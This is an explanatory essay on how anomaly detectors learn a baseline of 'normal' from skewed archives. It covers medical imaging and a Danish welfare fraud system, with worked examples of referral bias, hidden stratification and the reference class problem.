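# What counts as normal when a model learns its baseline from a skewed archive

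## How a model acquires a picture of what is normal

Anomaly detection is the search for records that differ markedly from what is normal, such as a fraudulent card payment, a cracked machine part or a tumour on a brain scan. An *anomaly detector* is a model that learns from records its builders take to be normal and then flags records unlike them. It needs no examples of what it has to find, which makes it appealing in medicine. Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI* that marking up scans by hand is slow and costly. In addition, a model trained on marked-up diseases can find only those diseases.

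The training records usually come from an *archive*, such as a hospital's stored scans or a research collection. The model uses them to form its *baseline*, the pattern against which it compares every new record. The procedure does not check whether the people in the archive resemble the *reference population*, the people whose variation should define normal. If they do not, the model can wrongly flag healthy people of a kind that is rare in the archive, and it can miss illness that was recorded as normal in the archive. Researchers have measured the problem best in medical imaging, brain measurement and laboratory medicine.

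### From archive to alarm

A builder collects records that appear normal, fits a model to them, uses it to score each new record, and compares the score with a cut-off. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) describe these steps in terms of probability. Let p⁺(x) be the density of truly normal records, which is high for values common among them and close to zero for very rare ones. An anomaly is any record x for which p⁺(x) is below some small number. The *anomaly score* rises as the density falls, for instance −log p⁺(x), and the *threshold* is the score above which the detector flags a record. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more illness but also flags more healthy people. The share of truly normal records that it flags is its *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate.

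The trouble is that almost nobody knows p⁺. The model has to estimate it from the archive, which has a density p of its own. Ruff and colleagues write the usual discrepancy as a mixture:

p = (1 − η) p⁺ + η p⁻

Here p⁻ is the density of abnormal records and η is the *contamination*, the fraction of abnormal records among those used as normal. In the 89 brain-scan studies that Behrendt and colleagues reviewed, the common practice is to set η to zero and treat the archive as clean, which is a strong assumption. The formula also assumes that an archive departs from normality only through sick records. An archive of only healthy people can still give a poor estimate of p⁺ if it holds them in the wrong proportions. *Referral bias* is one cause, because people enter many archives only after someone has decided to send them for a test.

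Ruff and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rarity. Among cats, a dog is an anomaly, while a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is only an outlier. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding the two are essentially the same. That is reasonable for the algorithms, but the distinction matters a great deal in a clinic, where a healthy person from a rarely recorded group is an outlier like the LaPerm.

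### Three ways of scoring a record

Detectors differ mainly in how they turn "unlike the archive" into a number. The simplest ones predict a single measurement from a person's age and sex and ask how far the real value lies from the prediction. Brain researchers call this normative modelling, and Alyas, Horsley and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Modelling in Neuroimaging*, compare it to the growth charts on which a paediatrician plots a child's height. *LoV3D* (2026), a system for reading brain scans of people with possible dementia, uses this version:

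z = (v − (α + β₁ · age + β₂ · male)) / σ

Here v is the measured volume of a brain region, adjusted for head size. The inner bracket is the volume the model predicts for a cognitively normal person of that age and sex. The variable "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and σ is the standard deviation of the prediction errors in the normal group. The result is a *deviation score*, or z-score. If the model predicts 4.0, σ is 0.4 and the measured value is 3.4, then z is −1.5.

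*LoV3D* labels a region normal when z is above −0.5, mildly shrunken between −0.5 and −1.5, and severely shrunken at −1.5 or below. Scores of −0.48 and −0.52 therefore get different labels, although the volumes barely differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of the cognitively normal group falls below −0.5 by construction. *LoV3D* defends that cut-off by noting that 20–40% of cognitively normal older people already have early amyloid pathology, the protein deposits associated with Alzheimer's disease. That is a fair reason for a sensitive cut-off, but it also means that a group chosen for normal cognition may include people with disease.

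The choice of baseline can reverse a finding, as in a case that Alyas and colleagues describe of a 19-year-old woman with epilepsy. They first scored the thickness of her cortex against 20 healthy people from the same site, with a linear correction for age and sex, and the map suggested widespread thickening. They then scored the same scan with a model already trained on a large healthy population, using the 20 people only to adjust it to the local scanner, and the map showed widespread thinning.

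Other detectors work on the whole image. Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, reviewed 33 studies of models that rebuild a scan and detect anomalies from what they fail to rebuild. The oldest design is the autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. A network trained only on healthy brains rebuilds healthy anatomy well. Given a brain with a tumour, it should return a "pseudo-healthy" version with ordinary tissue in place of the tumour. Subtracting one image from the other gives a map of differences, and adding up the map gives a score for the scan.

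That "should" carries a lot of weight. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, warn that nothing guarantees the network will remove the abnormality, in which case the difference is small and the detector misses it. The opposite failure is just as possible. Healthy anatomy that was scarce in the training scans may come back distorted, and the distortion counts as evidence of disease. (In their own tests on healthy brains, false alarms rose with age.)

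A third family of methods measures an image's distance from stored normal examples without rebuilding the image. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard method, PatchCore, to find defects in factory parts using only images of sound ones. A network already trained on everyday photographs converts each small patch of a normal image into a vector, a list of numbers describing its texture and shape, and the method stores these vectors in a memory bank. It converts the patches of a new image in the same way, finds the nearest stored vector for each, and bases the anomaly score on the patch furthest from its nearest match. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a typical set of 200–300 normal images yields some 200,000 vectors.

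It might seem that one stored example of a rare healthy pattern is enough to protect everyone who shares it. Several details of the method bear on this, and they pull in different directions:

- The bank is too large to search quickly, so PatchCore thins it. It keeps vectors that are spread as widely as possible, which favours rare patterns. In a small demonstration by Roth and colleagues, random thinning lost whole clusters.
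- When the nearest stored vector is itself far from its neighbours, PatchCore raises the score. Two people can be equally close to their nearest normal example, and the one whose example is rare will look more abnormal.
- The version in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* averages the distance over the nine nearest vectors, so that one unrepresentative entry has less influence. A rare but healthy entry loses influence too.

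A method can also combine these families. *BrainNorm* (2026) compares each region of a scan with healthy brains of the same age, but it uses learned features instead of measured volumes.

### A classifier learns a norm as well

Where a hospital has records labeled both "normal" and "abnormal", it can train a classifier instead of an anomaly detector. A classifier looks for the boundary that best separates the two sets of examples, whereas an anomaly detector estimates the region that normal records occupy and treats everything outside it as suspect. The abnormal examples make the classifier only partly independent of the archive's definition of health, because somebody had to decide which records to label normal.

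Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a public set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist reviewed the images and found that 40% of those showing degenerative joint disease were labelled "normal". The researchers suspect that radiologists leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which is sensible in practice. But a model trained on those labels learns that worn joints are often normal.

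### One archive, two groups

Suppose a model learns what is normal for a single measurement from a skewed archive, in which group A supplies 95% of the healthy records and group B supplies 5%. Healthy values average 100 in group A and 108 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The model fits one bell curve to both groups together.

The mean of the pooled records is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 108 = 100.4. Their variance is the within-group variance of 100 plus 0.95 × 0.05 × 8² = 3.04 for the gap between the groups, so their standard deviation is about 10.15. Since 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, the builder draws the limits at 100.4 ± 1.96 × 10.15, or about 80.5 and 120.3.

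The detector flags about 5% of healthy people overall, as its builder intended, but the rate is 4.7% in group A and 11.2% in group B. Nearly all the healthy people it flags in group B are flagged for values that are too high.

Suppose a member of group B who usually measures 108 develops a disease that lowers the value to 88. Limits drawn from group B alone would run from 88.4 to 127.6, so a detector using them would flag the new value. The pooled limits include 88, so the detector does not flag it. The table extends the example to a whole group of patients, assuming that illness shifts everyone's value by 20 and leaves the spread unchanged.

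| | Group A, pooled limits | Group B, pooled limits | Group B, own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people flagged | 4.7% | 11.2% | 5% |
| Ill people flagged, if illness lowers the value | 52% | 23% | 52% |
| Ill people flagged, if illness raises the value | 49% | 78% | 52% |

So the same skew makes the detector too strict with group B in one direction, causing false alarms, and too lenient in the other, causing misses. Moving both limits outward or inward cannot fix both faults. Collecting more data with the same mix would not help either, because even an archive ten times as large would give the same limits.

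### Why a good average can hide the fault

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal record scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means the detector cannot tell the two apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

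In the invented example, suppose the score is the distance from the pooled mean and the illness lowers values by 20 in both groups. If patients are split between the groups in the same 95:5 proportion, the overall AUROC is 0.85. It is 0.86 within group A. Within group B it is only 0.61, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but that group is too small to change the overall figure much.

The AUROC also does not depend on the threshold, only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its estimates were divided by 100, no woman would seem to need advanced surgery, but the AUROC would not change. Somebody still has to choose a threshold, and the choice is easy to get wrong. In several of the studies that Mahé and colleagues reviewed, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the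 best result on the test scans themselves. Frotscher and colleagues set theirs beforehand on separate scans and still found large differences in false-alarm rate between three sets of healthy people.

The fault is even harder to find when nobody has recorded who belongs to group B. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, where the data contain unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently from its average. Their limb X-ray classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Splitting results by age and sex will not necessarily expose such a group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories developers have recorded.

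Models often learn *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, give examples including hospital-specific markers, image resolution and patients' demographic traits. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a particularly bad shortcut in a model for detecting pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung. Of the positive test images, 80% showed a chest drain, which is the treatment. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who are still in danger. An anomaly detector has no disease label to predict, but its baseline can absorb incidental features in much the same way. If every normal scan came from one machine, that machine's image texture becomes part of the baseline.

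*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a model developed on high-resolution research scans, mostly of older patients, that a hospital then uses with ordinary scanners on patients of other ages, so that image quality and anatomy change together. This is especially awkward for an anomaly detector, because its function is to report departures from the training data, and images from a new scanner are such a departure.

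Anyone who builds or approves such a baseline therefore faces three questions. Can someone specify before training whose variation should count as normal? Can the learned norm be audited for the healthy people it flags and the illnesses it misses, even where the archive never recorded the relevant groups? Can it be corrected without shifting the errors onto other people? The two-group example shows that the answers depend on each other. Giving group B its own limits corrects both errors if the group's higher values are harmless, but if those values come from an untreated disease that is common in group B, the new limits would treat the disease as normal.

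## Deciding what normal should mean before training

In the two-group example, measuring more people from group B would show more precisely how high their values run, but not whether those higher values are harmless. Someone has to decide what will count as normal, and the best time to do so is before training, when nobody yet knows which definition will make the detector look good.

### Four meanings of one word

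A doctor who calls a finding normal may mean that it is common among similar people, that the person has no disease, that nobody needs to act on it, or that it has not changed since last time. Usually all four are true, but with age-related brain shrinkage, some can be true without the others.

In an example with invented figures, a man of 80 has an MRI scan after a fall. His left hippocampus, which is important for memory, measures 3.0 millilitres. Men of his age average 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so his deviation score is an ordinary −0.3. Two years earlier his left hippocampus measured 3.3 millilitres, so he has lost 9% of it, while men of his age typically lose about 2% in that time. A further test finds amyloid deposits in his brain. He has no trouble with his memory, and his clinic follows up only patients who do.

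| Meaning of "normal" | What settles it | Verdict on the man's hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Other men of his age | Normal, with a score of −0.3 |
| Free of disease | A test for the disease itself | Abnormal, if amyloid without symptoms is a disease |
| Needing no action | The clinic's rules for follow-up | Normal, until he reports memory trouble |
| Unchanged for him | His own earlier scan | Abnormal, with a loss of 9% instead of 2% |

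The second verdict has an "if" because researchers disagree about whether amyloid without symptoms is already Alzheimer's disease or only raises the risk of it.

Each meaning also calls for a different archive. To learn what is common, a model needs a fair sample of the population, including its sick members. A disease-free baseline needs people whom doctors have tested well enough to rule the disease out, and *LoV3D* could not assume this of its cognitively normal group. A baseline of findings that need no action needs recorded expert judgements, and a baseline of personal change needs repeat scans. Problems arise when a builder trains a model on an archive suited to one meaning of normal and a doctor reads its score using another.

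Comparing people with their own earlier scores may seem to avoid the problem of a skewed archive. *Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment* (Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga, 2026) uses an invented example to show what this comparison adds. Two people score 0.50 on a measure of behaviour that has a population average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so both are one standard deviation above average. The first person's earlier scores centre on 0.44 and the second's on 0.52, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. Today's score is therefore three standard deviations above the first person's usual level and one below the second's.

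A personal baseline describes what someone was like before, which may not have been healthy. If the man of 80 had already been ill at his first scan, a stable second scan would be no comfort. And when earlier measurements are few, the personal baseline has to borrow from the population. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga mix the two averages as follows:

personal baseline = λ · (own average) + (1 − λ) · (population average), with λ = n / (n + κ)

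Here n is the number of earlier measurements, and κ is a constant that sets how slowly the baseline becomes personal. If κ is 4, a single earlier scan gives λ = 0.2, so four-fifths of the "personal" baseline comes from the population and carries any skew in the archive.

### Which group to compare with

The man's score of −0.3 came from comparing him with other men of 80. Compared with men of 30, whose average might be 4.0 millilitres, the same hippocampus would score −2.9. He also belongs to the group of people who have had a fall, and perhaps to those with high blood pressure or a university degree. Each of these groups has its own average, and philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the reference class problem.

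In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the English logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). A doctor must decide whether to send a consumptive Englishman there. Both proportions are correct and the patient belongs to both groups, but they support opposite advice. The doctor needs a record of how consumptive English people fared in Madeira, and there may be none.

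Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule is sensible, but narrowing a class soon leaves too little data for reliable statistics. Dividing an archive of 10,000 healthy scans by sex, five age bands, whether the person smokes, and four makes of scanner gives 80 groups with an average of 125 people each. A limit meant to cut off the lowest 2.5% of such a group would rest on about three people. Groups in a real archive are uneven in size, so builders have the least data on the rarely recorded people for whom they most want separate limits.

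Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem arises in every leading account of probability, so crude counting is not the cause. His remedy is to treat probabilities as relative to a class from the start. For the man of 80, this means that −0.3 and −2.9 are both correct, each relative to its own group, and that he has no deviation score independent of a group. Hájek acknowledges that this leaves open which number to act on.

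Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024), in *To which reference class do you belong?*, apply the problem to norms for brain scans. They imagine two men with kidney cancer that has spread to the brain. One is 34, poor, exercises regularly and sometimes smokes. The other is 68 and well off, drinks heavily and exercises little, but does not smoke. The standard tool for estimating survival could give both the same score, although the other groups they belong to would shift the two estimates in different directions. For brain norms, the available data often determine the choice of group. Builders pool scans from many sites and can adjust only for what every site recorded, typically age and sex.

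### Whether biology can choose the group

The philosopher Christopher Boorse thought that biology could settle the choice. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977) takes as its reference class an age group of one sex of a species. The function of an organ or process is what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and its normal function is its statistically typical contribution in that class. A disease is an internal state that pushes some function below its typical efficiency, and health is the absence of disease.

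This account uses statistics without treating every rarity as an illness. A rare blood group is not a disease if the blood works as well as other people's, and neither is an unusually strong heart. Most anomaly detectors don't make this distinction, because their scores rise with distance from the baseline in any direction, whether or not the body is working worse.

The man of 80 is a harder case for Boorse. Boorse compares him with his own age group, so typical shrinkage is normal for him even if his memory is weaker than it was at 30. But a disease can be so common in an age group that it shapes what is typical there. Boorse saw this problem with conditions such as tooth decay, and he added that limits on function caused by the environment can count as disease even when nearly everyone has them. This addition may not cover a slow internal process such as the build-up of amyloid.

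In *What Is it to Be Healthy?* (2007), the philosopher Elisabeth Kingma asked why age and sex should define the reference class. If people with Down syndrome had their own class, the way their bodies typically work would count as healthy. If age played no part, much of ordinary ageing would count as disease. Biology can describe how each group functions, but she argues that no biological fact determines which groups are the right ones. Whoever chooses them has to judge which differences matter, so the account is not free of values.

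Boorse answered his critics in *A Second Rebuttal on Health* (2014). He argues that his theory analyses the concept pathologists actually use, and that this concept does not become a value judgement just because someone could construct a rival. That may be a good defence of a theory of medicine, but it gives little help to someone building a baseline, who has to choose among many more characteristics than age and sex. For example, a detector meant to find cancer in smokers' lungs should probably compare smokers with smokers, so that it does not flag all of them for ordinary smoking damage. A detector meant to find that damage must not use smokers as its baseline. The biology is the same in both cases, so Kingma is right on the practical point that the purpose decides the comparison group.

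Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and physician, rejected the idea that an average could define health. In *The Normal and the Pathological*, which began as a thesis in 1943, he describes a healthy organism as one that can cope with changes in its surroundings and set new norms for itself. Illness narrows the range of conditions it can tolerate. He distinguishes an anomaly, which is only a difference, from a pathological state, and gives the example of Napoleon, whose pulse was reportedly 40 beats a minute even when he was well.

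One objection is that a person with a small tumour may be able to cope with everything for a while. Tolerance also can't be seen in a single image, though doctors can measure some of it, for instance by recording the heart during exercise. Canguilhem's distinction still applies directly to detectors, since a high anomaly score shows only that something is an anomaly in his sense.

### Writing down which findings to ignore

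The problem is manageable for radiologists because they can list many harmless findings by name. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (Radiological Society of North America, 2024) describes how a Danish team did this for chest X-rays of 1,961 patients from four hospitals. The team called an X-ray "remarkable" if it had at least one abnormal finding, "unremarkable normal" if its only findings were on a list fixed in advance, and "completely normal" if it had no findings. Two chest radiologists applied the list without seeing the software's output.

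RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) shows what the group put in a category of the same name in an earlier study. One woman had a thin band of collapsed lung tissue. Another had an extra rib at the base of the neck, called a cervical rib. Two had slight bony spurs on the spine.

The software's developer also made its own judgment about what was unremarkable. The program in the 2024 study could detect 124 findings, and the developer classed 39 of them as unremarkable, according to the news report *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. The program scored each X-ray by its highest value for any of the other 85. The company therefore chose which findings could raise the score, although radiologists decided what counted as a correct answer.

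Such choices change how good a detector appears. In the earlier study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed no abnormality, and 28% of their 1,529 patients met that standard. The software classified ten abnormal X-rays as normal. Nine of them had only unremarkable findings, so they would not count as errors under a definition like the later one.

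The 2024 team graded missed findings by what a radiologist would do about them. A finding was "clinically insignificant" if the radiologist would mention it but expect no action, and "critical" if, for example, it called for an immediate telephone call to the referring doctor. One X-ray shows why a bare list of accepted findings is not enough. Hospital patients often have a catheter in a large vein, but this patient's catheter had possibly entered the wrong vein. The original report had treated the X-ray as unremarkable, but the team graded the finding as critical. The team acknowledged two weaknesses in the study, that only one radiologist did the grading and that "unremarkable" has no standard definition (Hall (2024), in *Could AI Help Mitigate Radiology Workloads for Unremarkable Chest X-Rays?*).

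*Using AI to Identify Chest Radiographs with No Actionable Disease* (Mansoor, Schmuecking and colleagues, 2023), a study by the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers, went further and defined normal as "no actionable disease". The researchers listed the possible abnormalities in each part of the chest and sorted them by whether they needed action. They accepted surgical clips, worn bones and a winding aorta, but not pacemakers or more than mild curvature of the spine. Of 14,057 American outpatients, 71% qualified. The Danish figure was lower, at 28%, because of differences in the patients as well as the definitions. The Danish group was older and included people in hospital wards and emergency departments.

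Mansoor and colleagues labelled their images from written reports, which adds another filter because reports can omit things visible in the image. In *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist compared 40 chest X-rays with their reports and found many such omissions. Most of the omitted findings were signs of age or routine medical devices, but some mattered clinically.

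Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that professional consensus or regulators should set the boundaries of "normal", and that manufacturers should disclose the criteria they used. They also point out that any list of findings is limited because an image doesn't always show whether anyone needs to act. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray.

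### When a difference has no fixed meaning

Such a list is much harder to write for behaviour. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga discuss software that measures gaze, facial movement and speech to help assess children for autism and related conditions. A model trained to separate diagnosed children from a comparison group can come to treat distance from that group as a sign of illness. They call it "normative bias" when such a distance is taken as sufficient evidence that something is wrong, without asking how the person functions or in what setting the behaviour occurred.

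Their examples include errors in both directions. Repetitive movements may help an autistic person stay calm, so a detector that counts them as symptoms could raise a false alarm. Other autistic people hide their traits, which makes them look closer to average without necessarily making them feel better. Equalising error rates between boys and girls, or between ethnic groups, would not fix this, because the model could still be measuring how closely each child resembles a typical one.

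Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga want to keep population norms and diagnosis. They propose that a system keep four kinds of information separate until the end: how unusual a measurement is in the population, how unusual it is for the person, the context, and the quality of the recording. If the camera stops capturing a child's eyes, for example, the system must record a missing value, not a neutral gaze. A separate rule then determines the next step, which can be a new recording instead of a referral.

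The proposed design has not yet been tested in a working system. Its success would depend heavily on the people who read its output, since a hurried reader may take "unusual" to mean "ill" however carefully the software separates the two. Still, a builder can adopt the basic rule with little effort, by requiring some evidence of harm or lost function before a deviation score leads to a diagnosis.

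### When unusual is the wrong target

Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays pensions, child benefits and other welfare in Denmark, uses models to choose which recipients to investigate for fraud or error. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes the search for "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns as a main principle behind them. The models look for statistical outliers using information such as the size of a household and who lives in it. Danish law does not clearly define an unusual living arrangement.

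Another model, "Model Abroad", scores the strength of a recipient's ties to other countries. The agency uses the score to prioritize groups with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Whether ties count as medium or strong depends on the other recipients, so a change in other people's circumstances could change a person's rating.

Amnesty argues that the models build in the majority's idea of a family and risk singling out migrants, disabled people, older people and those on low incomes. Its evidence concerns the design of the models. The false-alarm rate in each group remains unknown, because the agency released only redacted documents on some of the models and refused to provide the data needed to test for bias.

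Even so, the design has a weakness because it looks for unusual households, while the agency wants to find wrong payments. A household with three generations in one flat may be rare but fully entitled to its benefits, while a couple who falsely claim to live apart may look ordinary on paper. Rarity helps only if wrong payments are more frequent among unusual households, which someone has to establish by checking households chosen at random. Targeted investigations cannot show this. Suppose that 2% of households receive wrong payments, whatever their type, and that the agency investigates 900 unusual households and 100 ordinary ones. It will find about 18 cases among the unusual households and 2 among the ordinary ones, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model works.

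The agency replied to Amnesty International that its controls have a clear purpose, are proportionate and comply with Danish and European law. It rejected Amnesty's view that they amount to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act prohibits. The purpose is legitimate, and household composition does affect entitlement to some benefits, so the agency has a reason to look at it. But the agency gave no detailed evidence for its claims, and a lawful purpose does not show that unusual households are the right ones to investigate.

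Amnesty asked the European Commission to make clear that the ban covers systems of this kind. The Commission then published guidelines on prohibited practices in February 2025. One of their examples of banned scoring is a welfare agency estimating fraud risk from facts with no apparent bearing on fraud, such as a spouse's nationality. The guidelines also allow an agency to use relevant data that it has collected lawfully. The legality of the Danish household models is therefore debatable, and that of a score for foreign ties is more doubtful.

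### A specification for one detector

A builder can write most of these decisions on one page. The example below is for a hypothetical detector that sorts a hospital's outpatient chest X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who have an outpatient chest X-ray at this hospital, including those with stable chronic lung disease |
| Purpose | To move X-rays that need action within a week to the top of the reading list; a radiologist still reads every X-ray |
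| Meaning of normal | No finding that needs action within a week |
| Exclusions | Blurred or incomplete images, and patients within six weeks of chest surgery; a radiologist reads these without the detector |
| Accepted variation | Cervical ribs, slight wear of the spine, surgical clips and a winding aorta; catheters and pacemaker leads only if correctly placed |
| Cost of each error | Leaving an urgent X-ray in the ordinary queue is 40 times as bad as moving a harmless one forward |
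| Responsible | Two chest radiologists, a referring doctor and a patient representative, who sign and date the page before training |

The entry on chronic lung disease is the easiest to get wrong, because a builder might leave these patients out of the baseline on the grounds that they are not healthy. They will still come for X-rays, and a detector trained without images like theirs would flag most of those X-rays. Including the stable cases fits this purpose, since their X-rays do not need action within a week. If the hospital wanted to find undiagnosed lung disease instead, it would have to exclude the same images.

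The cost entry implies a rule for when to flag an X-ray. If p is the probability that the X-ray is urgent, moving it forward is worthwhile when 40p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/41 (about 2.4%). The figure of 40 is a judgement about harm, and people who disagree with it can argue for a different number. An anomaly score is not a probability, so the builder still has to find out how often X-rays with a given score are urgent.

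Before training, the builder can test the page by asking two radiologists who did not write it to each use it to label the same 50 borderline X-rays. Where they disagree, each can name the entry they relied on, and the group can rewrite it.

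## Tracing who entered the archive and who did not

The specification for the chest X-ray detector covers adults who have an outpatient chest X-ray at one hospital. The archive available to a builder seldom matches the specified population. Each record exists because somebody felt ill and saw a doctor who ordered a scan, or because somebody answered a letter from a research study. These steps filter who enters the archive, and a builder who knows them can often predict which healthy people the detector will flag by mistake.

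### Selection by image, by diagnosis and by both

Castro and colleagues describe the filtering with three variables. X is the image, Y is the diagnosis, and S is 1 if a record entered the archive and 0 if it did not. The training data then follow the distribution

P(X, Y | S = 1)

where the bar means "given", while the target population follows P(X, Y). The two are the same if entry was random, which Castro and colleagues think is rare. Otherwise the consequences depend on what influenced entry, and they draw each influence as an arrow pointing to S.

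| Entry depends on | Diagram | Example | What stays correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No arrow into S | A random sample of the population | Everything |
| The image | X → S | Doctors take a biopsy only from moles that look suspicious | P(Y \| X), the chance of disease given the image |
| The diagnosis | Y → S | A study recruits fixed numbers of ill and healthy people | P(X \| Y), the range of images among the ill and among the healthy |
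| Both | X → S ← Y | Researchers hand-pick cases for a benchmark | Neither, in general |

A classifier estimates P(Y | X), so in principle it can survive selection by image. An anomaly detector needs the range of healthy images, and Bayes' rule gives what it will find in the archive:

p(x | healthy, S = 1) = p⁺(x) · P(S = 1 | x, healthy) / P(S = 1 | healthy)

Here p⁺(x) is again the density of truly normal records. The fraction compares the chance of entry for healthy people whose image is x with the chance for healthy people in general. The baseline is right if entry depends only on the diagnosis, because the fraction is then 1 for every image. If entry depends on the image, the baseline is wrong, and the archive may be useless for a detector even if it was good enough for a classifier.

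Castro and colleagues list hospital admission as an example of selection by diagnosis. That holds only if doctors act on the diagnosis alone, but they usually refer someone for a scan before they have a diagnosis. They base the referral on symptoms and earlier tests, which are related to what the image will show.

### A harmless scar in two archives

The epidemiologist David Sackett included "referral filter bias" in a catalogue of research biases he published in 1979. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10% of healthy people have a harmless scar on one lung. The scar sometimes shows up on an X-ray and worries a doctor, so 30% of healthy people with it have a CT scan, compared with 5% of those without it. The scar would then appear in 40% of the healthy people scanned.

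Of 1,000 healthy people, 100 have the scar, and 30 of those have been scanned. Of the other 900, 45 have been scanned. The hospital's archive therefore holds 75 healthy people, and 30 of them (40%) have the scar. The fraction in the formula is 0.30/0.075, or 4, so the scar is four times as common in the archive as in the population. If the anomaly score is −log p, with natural logarithms, the score for the scar falls from 2.3 to 0.9. This benefits people with the scar, because the detector doesn't flag them, but harms patients with an early tumour that resembles the scar.

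Now suppose a volunteer study excludes anyone with a history of lung trouble, which turns away 90% of people with the scar, and accepts everyone else. Its archive holds 910 people, of whom 10, or 1.1%, have the scar, and the score rises to 4.5. A detector that flags the rarest 5% of its training records would flag the scar, and therefore one healthy person in ten.

Referral shapes real archives just as strongly. Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026), in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, reviewed 45 public collections of abdominal CT scans and assessed the 22 with at least 100 public cases. Going by the descriptions of the patients, 15 of those 22 consist of people with a tumour or suspected tumour.

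### Links that exist only in the archive

Selection can also create a link between two unrelated conditions. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described this in hospital records, using gallbladder disease and diabetes as his example (*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, 1946).

In the lung scar example, suppose 10% of healthy people have an unusual but harmless rib, independently of the scar, and doctors scan 30% of people who have either feature or both.

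| Healthy people | In the population | In the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Scar and unusual rib | 100 | 30 |
| Scar only | 900 | 270 |
| Unusual rib only | 900 | 270 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 405 |

In the population, 10% of people have the unusual rib, whether or not they have the scar. In the archive, 10% of people with the scar have the rib, but 40% of people without the scar do. A model that learns combinations of features would learn that people with one are less likely to have the other. It would then rate a healthy person with both as more unusual than the rarity of each feature on its own would justify.

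The guide *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* points out that people with several diseases are also more likely to be in hospital. In the example, if the two features were independent reasons for a scan, the referral rate for people with both would rise from 30% to 51%. The unusual rib would then occur in 16% of people with the scar in the archive, still far below 40%.

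A professor named Henschen reported that, in autopsies, arteriosclerosis and cancer occurred together less often than expected. In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls how he and the physician Willem van der Linden answered with a small numerical example. It showed that if the two diseases kill at different rates, the same pattern can appear among the dead even when the diseases are unrelated among the living. Autopsy records therefore could not settle whether the diseases were related.

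A builder can cause the same problem by narrowing an archive for convenience. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* imagines medical students who look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis. Those who use 10,000 randomly chosen charts find none. Those who use only charts from the rheumatology clinic conclude that gout may protect against arthritis. (A collider is a variable with two or more causes, such as a visit to that clinic.)

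### Cases that are too easy

A detector also looks better than it is if the sick people in its test are very sick and the healthy ones exceptionally healthy. This is called spectrum bias, and the idea goes back to a 1978 paper by the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives the example of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, for which a meta-analysis found accuracy 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without them. Another analysis, of 184 studies of diagnostic tests, found a threefold exaggeration of accuracy when researchers recruited patients and healthy controls separately.

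These multiples refer to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive test among the ill divided by the odds among the healthy. A test that is right for 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy has a ratio of 81. If that ratio is divided by three, the test is right for about 84% of each group, and if it is divided by 14, for about 71%.

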